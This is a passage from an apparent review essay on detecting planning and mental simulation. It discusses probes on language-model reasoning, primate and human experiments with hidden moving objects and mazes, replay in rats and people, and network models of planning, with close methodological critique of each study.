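A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than what its label describes. A model that reasons in text often names several candidates before settling on one. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe that seems to detect the model's decision may be detecting only the next word.

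In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the next candidate answer a model would name and another to predict its final answer. They used artificial reasoning problems that the model went on to answer correctly. They probed it only at points where it was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, so the next candidate and the final answer always differed.

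| Model | Next candidate named (%) | Chance (%) | Final answer (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 19.2 |

An ordinary answer probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only the last of these positions might have concluded that the model had already chosen its answer, although the probe was detecting only the word it was about to write.

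The probe might have been too weak to find the final answer earlier. To check, Han and colleagues added a representation of the right answer to the activations. Adding it at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect even a fairly weak signal of that kind. It could still have missed an answer that the model encodes differently. Unlike control tasks, planting a signal this way gives a measure of what a probe misses.

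The pattern reversed in another experiment, in which Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions and the probe used all the reasoning up to each point. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points on the final answer but by only 23.0 on the next letter mentioned. These gains are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. But even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points on the final answer. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't solving the questions itself.

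It is unclear why the final answer was readable early in one experiment but not the other, because the two differed in model, task, positions and probe. An attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

Han and colleagues also steered the model's activations along the probe's direction. This changed none of 400 final answers, but it was a preliminary check that the method worked, so they drew no conclusion from it. They then replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This test was exploratory, and because the swap replaced everything the model needs to write a name,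 the name was likely to change. Still, the results suggest that the model can be about to write one candidate's name without having chosen that candidate as its answer.

The same ambiguity affects probes for an agent's next move. In the grid-world study, the decoder predicted the first move more accurately after reasoning, but some of that gain could have arisen because the model was about to write the move. Detours are a better test for a plan because the next move leads away from the goal, so a probe can't identify the destination from the next move alone.

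## How monkeys and humans simulate an unseen moving object

When a ball rolls behind a screen, its speed and direction determine where it is at every moment, so researchers can label its position correctly even though nobody can see it. This makes a hidden ball a good test of mental simulation, but not of planning, because the observer cannot affect the ball's path and so has no alternatives to choose between.

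*Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025) describes a long dispute about how people predict the movement of objects they cannot see. One side holds that people run an internal model of the scene, updating the positions of objects over short intervals. Consistent with this, physics simulations with some added noise predict many human judgements, such as whether a tower of blocks will fall. The other side holds that people use learned shortcuts that go straight from the scene to the answer. Some experiments suggest that these shortcuts are good enough for most purposes but rather inflexible.

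The two accounts predict different activity while the object is out of sight. Suppose a ball disappears at height 2, rises by one unit per step, bounces off a ceiling at height 5 and reaches the edge of the screen after five steps. A brain that simulates the ball should represent the heights 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 in turn. A brain that uses a shortcut could represent the final height, 3, straight away and hold it until the response. Both would give the right answer, so they are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone. A brain might also do both, starting with a quick estimate and refining it by simulation.

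### Intercepting the ball

*Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* (Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri, 2022) used a game based on Pong to study how monkeys and humans simulate an unseen moving object. A ball crosses the screen from left to right, and the player moves a paddle up or down the right edge to meet it. The ball may bounce once off the top or bottom wall. It is visible for about 1.2 seconds, then hidden behind a large rectangle for about 0.9 seconds.

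Twelve humans and two monkeys played with the same 200 combinations of starting position and velocity. The monkeys learned the game with the ball in full view and did well in their first session with the rectangle. They initially practised on 50 of the combinations, then did equally well on their first attempt at each of the other 150. They can't have memorised a response to every starting position, but they might have learned a general shortcut that also worked for new positions in the same range.

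The researchers then measured how far above or below the ball the paddle ended up on average in each of the 200 conditions. Humans and monkeys made very similar errors. After adjusting for noise, the monkeys' errors had a correlation of 0.89 with the humans', compared with 0.95 between humans. A linear model based on the ball's position and velocity, either at the start of the trial or when it disappeared, explained less than 5% of the variation in errors.

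To find out what kind of computation produces these mistakes, Rajalingham and colleagues trained several hundred small recurrent networks to play the game. They trained all the networks to put the paddle in the right place at the end. They also trained some to output the ball's position from moment to moment, either only while it was visible or throughout the trial. None of the networks learned from human or monkey behaviour.

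Networks trained only to intercept the ball could do so without tracking it, so the game doesn't require simulation. But networks that tracked the hidden ball made mistakes more like those of humans. A linear decoder's accuracy at reading the hidden ball's position from a network explained 36% of the variation in how closely the network's errors matched those of humans, and 39% for monkeys. The network's performance at the game explained about 1% or less.

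Tracking a ball also makes a network's activity change slowly and smoothly, and this alone might make its behaviour more primate-like. The researchers tested this by training other networks to have slow, smooth activity but not to track the ball. These networks resembled humans and monkeys more than those trained only to intercept, but less than those that tracked the ball. Smoothness therefore explains part of the result but probably not all of it.

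Humans and monkeys made larger errors when the ball moved further up or down behind the rectangle, as if their estimates were pulled towards its last visible height. The networks with the most primate-like errors did the same. Rajalingham and colleagues interpret this as a noisy simulation biased by experience, but a shortcut that gave too much weight to the last visible height would produce similar errors. The behavioural evidence therefore favours simulation only modestly.

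### Reading the hidden ball from frontal cortex

For the 2025 study, the researchers recorded from the dorsomedial frontal cortex (DMFC) of two monkeys playing the game. This region lies near the top of the brain and is involved in timing and in eye and hand movements. The researchers analysed 1,889 neurons, 1,552 from one monkey and 337 from the other, in 79 of the 200 conditions. The ball bounced in 26 of those 79.

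The researchers summarised the activity of all the neurons with a smaller set of shared patterns, then trained a linear decoder to predict the ball's horizontal and vertical positions from these patterns. They trained the decoder on half the conditions and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. The decoded and true positions correlated at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. In a linear fit, a correlation of 0.83 would mean a typical vertical error of a little over half the standard deviation of the ball's height. The errors did not differ significantly between the visible and hidden periods.

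The decoder's training data included both the visible and hidden periods, with the ball's true position as the label throughout. Its accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the brain represents seen and unseen balls in the same way. If one group of neurons tracked the ball only while it was visible and another only while it was hidden, a linear decoder could give weights to both groups and still work throughout the trial, because the silent group would contribute nothing. A stricter test would be to train a decoder on the visible period and test it on the hidden one, like applying the place map from a running rat to its activity at rest.

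The researchers also averaged each neuron's activity over repeated trials and combined neurons from different recording sessions, so the decoded path is based on averages. If the monkey's estimate jumped from the last visible height to the final one at a different moment on each trial, averaging could make the jumps look like a smooth movement.

### Time, gaze and the coming response

The horizontal result is easier to explain without simulation. The ball always moves right at a constant speed within each trial, so its horizontal position is closely related to the time since the trial began. DMFC neurons change their activity strongly over time, and other studies have linked the region to timing. Because the ball's speed varies between trials, a timing signal could give only its rough position.

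The monkeys could look wherever they liked. Their eyes stayed fairly close to the ball even when it was hidden, though they also often jumped to the paddle and to points in between. A decoder might therefore locate the ball partly from activity that reflects where the monkey was looking or moving the paddle.

Rajalingham and colleagues controlled for these possibilities in two ways. First, they used linear regression to remove the influence of time and of eye and hand movements from the decoding results. The correlation between decoded and true positions remained above 0.6 for every variable they controlled for. Second, they predicted each neuron's activity from variables describing the ball, the eyes and the hand, and calculated how much the ball variables added:

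U_ball = R²(ball, eye, hand) − R²(eye, hand).

Here R² is the share of a neuron's variance that a model explains on data it was not fitted to. The analysis resembles the method of Hewitt and colleagues, which measures what activations add to a baseline. The ball's unique contribution was larger than the eyes' or the hand's in both periods, so it is unlikely that the decoder was reading only eye or hand movements.

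However, this second analysis had no variable for elapsed time. If a neuron simply became more active as the trial went on, the analysis could wrongly attribute some of that increase to the ball's horizontal position. The first analysis controlled for time, so the two controls complement each other.

Neither control rules out a fixed signal about where the ball will end up. Suppose the ball travels in a straight line from height y₀ to height y₁, so that after a fraction τ of the journey its height is (1 − τ)y₀ + τy₁. Suppose also that the brain represents only y₀ and y₁, and that these representations stay constant during the trial. The best fixed linear decoder would then output the average of y₀ and y₁. If the two heights vary independently and by the same amount across trials, the correlation between this average and the moving ball's height, pooled over all moments of all trials, is √(3/4).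 This is about 0.87, higher than the 0.83 from the recordings.

Such a fixed signal is unlikely to explain the whole result. Its output would be exactly right halfway through the journey but would correlate with the ball's height at only about 0.71 at either end, while the DMFC decoder was about equally accurate throughout. The decoder also generalised across trials with and without a bounce, and an average of two heights can't follow a ball that rises to the ceiling and comes down again. Still, the pooled correlation is weaker evidence of tracking than it seems. It would help to know how well the decoder follows the ball within each trial after subtracting that trial's average height.

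DMFC seems to contain an early signal about the ball's endpoint. From about 250 milliseconds after the ball started to move, a decoder could predict its final height better than chance. Errors in this early prediction were also related to where the monkeys later put the paddle, which suggests the signal might influence their response.

The decoder may be partly responsible for this apparent shortcut. When the researchers decoded the ball's position and velocity and predicted the endpoint from those, they did almost as well. The early activity may therefore describe only the ball's current movement, which the decoder learned to extrapolate, much as the corridor agent's probe did. For this reason, the researchers urge caution about the early signal. They also note that decoding can't show whether the monkeys use it.

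### Predicting a fall through obstacles

In the Pong game, the ball changes direction at most once, and the player sees the start of its path. *Behavioral and oculomotor evidence for visual simulation of object movement* (Ahuja and Sheinberg, 2019) used a harder problem. Participants saw a motionless ball above a set of tilted planks and had to predict where it would go if it fell. The later version, called Planko, has ten planks and two catchers at the bottom, and the player presses one of two buttons to predict which catcher the ball will land in.

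In *A Role for Visual Areas in Physics Simulations*, Ahuja, Desrochers and Sheinberg (2022) scanned the brains of 12 people playing this game. The players chose the right catcher 89.8% of the time. They took longer when the ball would hit four planks rather than two, but were no less accurate. We would expect this delay if they followed the ball from plank to plank, but a single-step shortcut would not obviously cause it.

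The researchers also moved the planks slightly in a physics program and recalculated the ball's fall thousands of times for each board. Players were slower and less accurate on boards where these small changes often sent the ball somewhere else. This is weaker evidence of simulation, because nearly identical pictures of such a board have different answers, which would also make it hard for players using a shortcut.

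During brain imaging, the participants did three versions of the task. In one, they predicted the ball's fall on a static board. In another, the ball dropped at once and they reported where it landed. In the control version, they judged whether most of the planks on a static board were horizontal or vertical. The researchers used moving dots to find the brain areas that respond to motion, including area MT, and then measured how similar the activity in these areas was across the three versions.

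In all 12 participants, activity during prediction was closer to activity during the real fall than to activity during the control task, even though the prediction and control tasks both used static boards. The effect also appeared in MT alone and in a part of the parietal cortex, but not in an area involved in recognising objects or in a frontal area that helps direct eye movements. Ahuja and colleagues used the result in the frontal area to argue that similar eye movements did not cause the effect. But with 12 people, the lack of a significant difference in one eye-movement area does not rule out a role for eye movements.

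Their measure of similarity is also a problem. They treated the activity of the voxels, the small volumes of brain in each scan, as a point in space and measured the straight-line distance between points. This distance depends on how active an area is overall, as well as on which voxels are most active. Suppose two voxels have activities of (5, 3) while a person watches the ball fall, (3, 5) during prediction and (1, 1) during the control task. Prediction is 2.8 units from watching and 4.5 from the control, even though the first voxel is more active during watching and the second is more active during prediction. Prediction could therefore appear more similar to watching than to the control simply because it made motion areas more active.

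*Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* gives a reason to expect extra activity of this kind. It reports that MT responded more strongly to static scenes in which something was about to move, such as an unstable stack of objects, than to stable ones. But the pattern of activity in MT contained no significant information about stability. MT can therefore become more active when people expect motion, without its pattern showing what they expect to happen.

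Evidence from hidden moving targets is also mixed, and the review *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* calls the role of visual motion areas controversial. In monkeys, some studies found no consistent activity for a hidden target in MST, a motion area next to MT, while others found activity for imagined targets in MST but not in MT. Frontal areas involved in movement responded more consistently.

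Even a perfect match between prediction and watching would not reveal the steps of a simulation, because each brain image took two seconds and the analysis produced one average pattern per person for each version of the task. The analysis could show that prediction resembles watching a ball fall, but not that activity followed the path on a particular board. Other imaging comes somewhat closer to showing that. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* describes earlier work in which early visual areas represented a hidden ball's path in a similar way to when people saw the ball fall. It also reports that signals from the parietal cortex to these areas became stronger during the task, as one might expect if the brain were generating the path internally.

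### Monkeys playing Planko

Ahuja, Yusif Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Monkeys engage in visual simulation to solve complex problems*, taught the game to two monkeys. Training started with one plank and sometimes included a faint trail showing where the ball would go. At first, adding planks hurt the monkeys' performance, and one monkey that had mastered a single plank fell to chance with two. After about 25 sessions, adding planks no longer hurt their performance. The monkeys then progressed quickly to ten planks and kept their accuracy even the first time they saw each new number of planks. They had evidently found a more general strategy, though it may not have been simulation.

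The researchers then tested each monkey on 192 new boards. Like the humans, both monkeys did worse on boards where small changes to the planks often changed the outcome. Their eye movements also suggested simulation. The monkeys looked around the static board before responding and followed the falling ball afterward. The areas they looked at before and after responding overlapped more for the same board than when the researchers paired eye movements from different boards.

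This overlap could come partly from the planned response. A monkey that has decided on the left catcher may look at it before pressing the button. If the choice is correct, it will look there again when the ball lands. Pairing eye movements at random would often match a trial that ended on the left with one that ended on the right, which lowers the overlap expected by chance. Pairing only boards with the same outcome would be a better control.

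The researchers planned to scan both monkeys, but one became afraid of the scanner, so the results come from one animal. Its motion areas were more active during prediction than during the control task, although nothing on the screen moved in either task. The researchers compared activity patterns with a rank correlation, which a uniform increase in activity can't affect. This avoids the main problem with the human analysis. Patterns during prediction had a correlation of 0.45 with those during watching and 0.20 with those during the control task.

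To check the result's reliability, Ahuja and colleagues pooled the monkey with the 12 humans and repeated the test, leaving out one participant at a time. The difference was significant every time. However, leaving out the monkey repeats the human result, and leaving out a human still leaves 11 humans among the 12 participants. The test therefore shows that the monkey's result is consistent with the human ones, but not that the effect is common among monkeys. Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Monkeys have a mind's eye, too* calls the study the strongest evidence yet that monkeys can simulate visually. That may be true of Planko as a whole, but the imaging contributes less to that evidence than the behaviour does.

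### A network that learned the path unprompted

Ahuja and colleagues also trained two networks on 200,000 Planko boards. One was a small feedforward network, and the other was a recurrent network that processed each board for 24 steps, with connections between neighbouring locations. Both learned only to predict whether the ball would land on the left or the right, and neither received any information about its path.

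After training, the researchers fixed the networks' weights and trained 16 decoders to predict 16 evenly spaced points along the ball's path from the networks' activity. As a baseline, they trained the same decoders on the input pictures of the boards. On 5,000 new boards, 12 of the 16 decoders did better with the recurrent network's activity than with the pictures, mostly for points in the later part of the fall. Only one did better with the feedforward network's activity than with the pictures. Training to predict the outcome therefore seems to have led the recurrent network to represent the path as well.

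This is a stronger result than decoding from a network trained to track a ball, because the training did not require a path. But the feedforward network is a weak comparison. It had one layer of filters covering 3 × 3 pixels on a 64 × 64 board, so each unit received input from only a tiny part of the scene. The recurrent network could pass information much further. As with the Sokoban agent, an untrained copy would be a better comparison.

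The decoders also had several layers and were trained on the true positions, so they may have filled in parts of the path that the network did not represent. The analysis tested whether each point could be decoded, but not whether the network computed the points in order. If the network simulates the fall, early points should become decodable before later ones. If the whole path appears at once, or grows from both ends as routes do in the Sokoban agent, the network may have found the path without simulating the ball's movement.

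### What a match between a network and a brain can show

Both groups use networks as evidence about the brain. They reason that monkeys probably simulate if networks that simulate resemble monkeys more than networks that don't.

In the Planko study, the recurrent network was less certain about the boards that the monkeys got wrong than about the ones they got right. The feedforward network showed no significant difference. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' strategy resembles the recurrent network's. But some boards are difficult for any good player, because a tiny change to a plank sends the ball to the other side. Judging by the reported statistics, the recurrent network was also more accurate than the feedforward one, so it may simply have been better at recognising which boards were hard. An equally accurate feedforward network would make a fairer comparison.

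The Pong study deals with this problem better. Rajalingham and colleagues compared the DMFC recordings with four classes of network, 48 networks in each, that they had built before making the recordings. For each network and for the brain, they measured how different the activity was between every pair of moments while the ball was hidden. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of distances and corrected it for noise:

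match = r(network, brain) / √(r(network, network) × r(brain, brain)).

Each term in the denominator measures how well two halves of the same system's data agree, so an exact replica of the brain would be expected to score 1 even with noisy recordings.

The networks trained to track the hidden ball matched DMFC better than the others. Across all the networks, how accurately a decoder could read the hidden ball's position explained 52% of the variation in the match. The relationship also held among networks trained only to intercept, where it explained 31%. The better match was not a result of playing more like the monkeys, whose average errors were 0.84 and 1.02 degrees of visual angle:

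| What the network learned to do | Average error at interception (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Intercept only | 1.72 |
| Intercept and track the visible ball | 1.88 |
| Intercept and track throughout, with separate outputs for the two periods | 2.02 |
| Intercept and track throughout, with one output | 2.25 |

The classes of network that matched the brain best were the worst at intercepting the ball. The comparison shows that a network can intercept the ball without having activity much like DMFC's, and that the resemblance increases with how clearly the network represents the hidden ball. Decoding from DMFC alone can't show this. The researchers had already built the networks, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the recordings.

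But a network and a brain can also resemble each other because they face the same demands. The ball's horizontal position rises steadily throughout the trial, so a network that tracks it must contain a signal that rises steadily too. DMFC may have such a signal because it tracks elapsed time. Both systems would then have similar activity at moments close together and different activity at moments far apart, whether or not the monkey simulated the ball. Training networks to output the elapsed time instead of the ball's position would show how much of the match a shared timing signal explains. The brain comparison also left out the networks trained to have smooth activity, which had accounted for part of the match in behaviour.

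Comparing the classes also doesn't settle whether seen and unseen balls share a format, because networks with one output for both periods matched DMFC about as well as networks with separate outputs. Rajalingham and colleagues favour a shared format because their single decoder worked throughout the trial, but a decoder trained on both periods could work throughout even if the formats differed.

However, none of the networks had DMFC's early, sustained signal about the endpoint. Their predictions of the endpoint improved gradually over the trial. Even the networks most similar to the brain therefore lack something that may be part of how monkeys play the game, possibly a quick estimate that simulation then refines.

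Different computations can also produce a readable position. One system might work out each new position from the last, as in mental simulation, while another might remember where the ball disappeared and its velocity, then calculate the current position from the elapsed time. A decoder could follow the ball equally well in both. To tell them apart, an experimenter could shift the represented position upwards halfway through the hidden period, leaving the represented velocity and time unchanged. In the first system, the later positions should shift too, and the paddle should end up too high, unless there is a bounce. In the second, the represented position should soon return to its original path. Researchers could already try this on the networks that best match DMFC. In monkeys, they would first need a way to change the represented position without moving the eyes or the hand.

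## Multi-step plans in the brain and in networks that model it

In 2006, Mushiake and colleagues recorded brain activity in monkeys guiding a cursor through a maze, which requires choosing a route, unlike waiting for a hidden ball. As Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, the monkeys used a joystick to move the cursor from the centre of the maze to a goal three moves away. They saw the goal first and then had to wait, which gave the researchers time to look for a plan before any movement.

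### Three moves at once

During the wait, separate groups of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, represented different steps of the route. One neuron might be active when the first move would be right, and another when the second would be left. The brain therefore held the whole sequence at once instead of running through it one move at a time. In the primary motor cortex, which helps to control the muscles, activity mostly reflected the monkey's arm movements. The prefrontal neurons seem to have represented where the cursor would go, regardless of the arm movements needed. The Sokoban agent's path channels similarly separate early moves from later ones.

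These recordings are good evidence that the monkeys had formed a sequence before they moved, but they don't show how the monkeys arrived at it. A monkey that had memorised three moves for each goal might well have the same activity. Donnarumma and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys watched three targets light up and, after a delay, had to look at them in the same order. These monkeys had nothing to plan, because they had just seen the sequence. Yet during the delay their prefrontal activity again had a nearly separate pattern for each position in the sequence. A decoder that finds three future steps in this region may therefore have found a plan or a memory, and we can't distinguish them by the format of the activity alone.

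### Travelling between unseen landmarks

Memorised responses are easier to rule out when the monkey has to make a journey it has never practised. In *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024) taught two monkeys the order of six pictures spaced evenly along a line. In each trial, a monkey saw a starting picture and a target picture. With the pictures hidden, it then pushed a joystick left or right to travel along the line, and let go when it judged that it had reached the target. The speed was constant and neighbouring pictures were 0.65 seconds apart, so a target three pictures away required a push of 1.95 seconds.

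Six pictures give 30 combinations of start and target. The monkeys practised on 15 of them and then did well on the other 15 from the first session, so they must have learned the line's layout and used it to work out new journeys.

A monkey could still do this either by working out the total duration and timing a single interval, or by going through the pictures in its mind. To find out which it did, the researchers recorded from the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that is involved in navigation. In about 37% of the neurons, activity rose and fell rhythmically during the movement, typically with a period close to 0.65 seconds. The monkeys' eye and hand movements had no such rhythm. The neural rhythm was weaker between trials and on trials that the monkeys got wrong.

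The monkeys' timing errors support the same conclusion. When animals time a single interval, their errors usually grow in proportion to its length. If a monkey restarts its timing at each imagined picture, the errors from the separate stretches partly cancel. Suppose the typical error over one stretch is 0.1 seconds. Over five stretches, a single timer would be off by about 0.5 seconds, but a timer that restarted at each picture, with independent errors, would be off by only about 0.22 seconds (0.1 × √5). A model that restarted its timing at each picture fitted both monkeys' behaviour better than a model with a single timer.

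This is some of the best evidence for mental simulation in any animal, because the activity seems to mark states between the start and the end. But we can tell from the rhythm only that the monkey had passed a picture, not which one, and near the end of the movement the neurons reflected the distance travelled more than the identity of either picture. Neupane and colleagues also found the rhythm while the monkey was already moving, after it had chosen a direction, and on a line there was only one sensible choice. The activity probably helped the monkey carry out its decision, whereas the prefrontal activity in the maze came before the first move.

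### Finding imagined sequences in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into human brains, so they often look for imagined sequences with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head many times per second. Suppose a task leads people through pictures of a house, a dog, a shoe and a cup, in that order. The researchers first show the pictures one at a time in random order and train a classifier to recognise the brain activity for each one. They then apply the classifiers while the person plans or rests with no pictures in view. The classifiers produce one score per picture, perhaps every 10 milliseconds.

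If the person runs through the sequence with 40 milliseconds between pictures, a high score for the house should tend to come 40 milliseconds before a high score for the dog. Nobody knows the speed in advance, so the researchers try many lags and measure how well earlier scores predict later ones in the task's order at each lag. They often subtract the same measure for the reverse order, to separate forward from backward replay.

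The classifiers learn each picture separately, so the order of the decoded pictures can't come from them. This is an advantage over decoders trained on whole routes, which may learn what typical routes look like. But the method assumes that imagining a picture and seeing it produce similar activity, as the Game of Life decoder assumed that imagined boards have the same format as real ones.

The researchers then test whether the sequence is stronger than chance by repeating the analysis for every possible order of the pictures, such as dog, cup, house, shoe. For each order they take the strongest result at any lag, because they also searched many lags for the true order. Comparing the orders guards against effects that all the pictures share. For example, a brain rhythm of ten cycles per second could make every picture's score rise and fall together, but this would affect the results for the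 wrong orders too.

Four pictures have only 24 possible orders, so even if the true order gives the strongest result, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. If the researchers would accept a strong result in either direction, the true order and its reverse count as one, and the lowest possible probability is 1 in 12. Some wrong orders, such as house, dog, cup, shoe, also contain a correct step (here, house to dog), so real replay would raise their results too.

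Weak signals are a bigger problem, and they make a failure to find replay only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, and imagining a picture raises its score by 1 for a single 10-millisecond sample. If the person replays the sequence once per second, the correlation between the house score and the dog score at the right lag is only about 0.01. In one minute of data, or 6,000 samples, unrelated noise typically gives correlations of about 0.013 in either direction, so sixty replays could pass unnoticed. The researchers would need roughly 15 minutes of data for the correlation to reach three times the noise. If each picture raised its score by half as much, the correlation would fall to a quarter, and they would need 16 times as much data. Combining several steps and many participants helps, but neighbouring samples in real recordings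 also resemble each other, which makes the noise worse.

Detecting replay does not establish what it is for. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared replay before and after a choice. Before the choice, people's rapid replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning would help them more. After they had learned the outcome, with no further action coming up, replay instead favoured paths they had visited less often in the recent past, which looks more like a way to preserve memories. A decoder would recover ordered sequences of states in both cases, so the link between replay and the benefit of planning is better evidence of planning than the sequence itself. That link is a correlation, and a person might replay more paths in those trials without using them to choose.

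Slower recording methods, such as functional MRI, can't directly show the order of events in a sequence that lasts less than a second. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes a functional MRI experiment that relied on the task instead. To find the new best choice, people had to combine what they had learned at different times about where each first choice led and which rewards were now available there. Reactivation of the first stage during rest suggests that they were joining these memories, but doesn't show the steps in which they did so.

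### A network that can stop to imagine

An artificial network can help here if its designers know exactly when it imagines something. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a recurrent agent in a 4 × 4 maze with a hidden goal. The agent explores until it finds the goal, then has to return to it from random squares as often as possible until 20 seconds have passed. Each move takes 400 milliseconds.

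At any point, the agent can perform a 120-millisecond *rollout* instead of moving. It samples an imagined action from its policy, predicts the next square, and repeats this for up to eight steps, stopping early if it predicts that it has reached the goal. The network then receives the imagined actions as extra input, along with whether they led to the goal. Since a rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average.

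Jensen and colleagues built in the rollouts and trained the network to predict the goal and the next square, but the agent had to learn when to use rollouts and how to respond to them. After training, it chose to run a rollout in about 30% of its decisions.

They then tested how the outcome of a rollout affected the agent's next move. Starting from the same history, they sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the imagined goal and one that didn't. The agent became more likely to take the first imagined step after a successful rollout and less likely after an unsuccessful one. This directly meets all three conditions for planning, since the agent forms a course of action, a predicted result counts for or against it, and that result changes what the agent does.

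When the researchers forced the agent to run more rollouts before moving, it found shorter ways back to the goal, with improvements up to at least 15 rollouts. The benefit was much smaller when they ran the same number of rollouts but withheld the results from the network, so extra processing time alone can't explain it. Forbidding rollouts reduced the agent's reward, and so did running the same number at random times.

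### Human thinking times and rat replays

The researchers compared the agent with 94 people who played the same game online. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by subtracting the time needed just to see the maze and press a key. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move from a new square. The agent also ran more rollouts in these situations.

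People's thinking times had a small but real correlation with the agent's probability of running a rollout, averaging 0.186, or about 3% of the variation. Distance to the goal predicted thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.272. After controlling for distance, the correlation with the agent fell to 0.070, or about half a percent of the variation. Individual reaction times are too noisy for any model to predict well, but the agent adds little to what distance already predicts.

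The match supports the idea that people balance the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, but it provides little evidence about what they do while they think. In particular, it does not show that they imagine one path after another. In the Sokoban agent, activation spreads along the board, so longer routes also take more time to connect. A person whose brain worked like that would also think for longer when far from the goal.

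Recordings from rats come closer to showing what a plan contains. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed hippocampal recordings from an earlier experiment in which rats alternated between returning to a "home" location in a maze and searching for a reward at an unknown "away" location. The maze's walls and the home location changed between sessions. They used the usual labelled decoder rather than a hidden Markov model, and treated any decoded run of at least three adjacent squares as a replay.

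The replays crossed walls less often and passed through the home location more often than chance would predict. The researchers called a replay successful if it reached home without crossing a wall. The rat's next move matched the first replayed step more often after successful replays than after unsuccessful ones. This difference was not significant on away trips, where the rat couldn't know which path would succeed.

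This resembles the agent, but it doesn't show that replay influenced the rat, because a rat that already knew the way home would tend both to replay good paths and to follow them. In the agent, the researchers could hold the history fixed and change only the rollout. They couldn't do that in a rat, so they looked at cases where a rat made at least three replays in a row without moving. If each replay improves the rat's policy, later replays should reach home more often, and they did. The increase over the first replay was significant for the third (p = 0.009) but not quite significant for the second (p = 0.068).

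The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that a rat may be less likely to replay again after a success. Suppose that each replay has a 40% chance of success regardless of earlier ones, and that a rat always replays again after a failure but only half the time after a success. Among the sequences that reach a third replay, the first and second would have succeeded only 25% of the time, because many successes ended the sequence early. The third would still succeed 40% of the time, so the rats would seem to improve even though their chance of success had not changed.

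In this example the second replay does no better than the first, so an increase from the first to the second would count against the explanation. However, the evidence for that comparison is weaker. The researchers point out that the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so they had less reason to stop after a success.

The agent shows that such rollouts could help a brain plan, and what replay might look like if the brain used them. Because its designers built the rollouts in, it can't show that a network would develop them by itself. Its resemblance to the brain also can't establish that the rat's replays serve the same function as the agent's rollouts.

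### A network that holds every step at once

A rollout visits imagined states one after another, whereas the monkeys' prefrontal neurons represented three moves at once. The *spacetime attractor* is a proposed model of how a network that represents moves simultaneously could plan. It is an attractor network, meaning that its activity settles into stable patterns, and each of these patterns represents a whole path.

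Each neuron represents the agent being at one location after a certain number of moves. One group represents where the agent is now, the next where it will be after one move, the next after two, and so on. Neurons in neighbouring groups excite each other only if the agent can move between their locations in one step, so the connections contain a world model. The first group receives the agent's current location as input, and each later group receives the reward available at every location at its time step.

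If r(δ, i) is the activity for being at location i after δ moves, the settled pattern satisfies

r(δ, i) ∝ exp(β R(δ, i)) · Σ_j A(i, j) r(δ − 1, j) · Σ_k A(k, i) r(δ + 1, k).

Here R is the reward and β sets its weight. A(i, j) is 1 if the agent can move from j to i and 0 otherwise. The first sum is large if the agent could have come from somewhere it plans to be one step earlier. The second is large if the agent can go on to somewhere it plans to be one step later. Within each group, the activities add up to 1.

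A three-step example shows how a distant reward can decide the first move. From the start, the agent can go to A or B. A leads to C, and C leads to the goal G. B leads only to D, a dead end where the agent has to stay. There is a reward at G on the third step, and suppose it multiplies the activity there by 9. At first the network has no preference. We then update the groups in turn, starting with the last:

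| | First step: A / B (%) | Second step: C / D (%) | Third step: G / D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| After one pass | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| After two passes | 99.9 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 98.8 / 1.2 |

In the first pass, G gets 9 × 0.5 and D gets 1 × 0.5, so G takes 90% of the third group. G then supports C, because C is the only way to reach G, and C supports A. The agent moves to A, although neither A nor C has any reward. A wall between C and G would remove their connection, so the reward could no longer support A. The actual model updates all its groups gradually and at the same time, but the reward spreads backward through the connections in the same way.

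After the agent moves, the rest of the plan shifts down by one group, so the second step becomes the first. Separate groups also let the network use rewards that appear and disappear. In simulations, the spacetime attractor planned a route to intercept a moving goal. A standard alternative, which averages the agent's expected visits to each location over time, failed because it doesn't record when the agent will be there.

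The model can also produce impossible plans. If the reward input is too strong compared with the connections, the activity may jump straight from the start to the goal. A researcher who decoded only the last step would find the right destination but no usable route to it.

### Whether trained networks find the same solution

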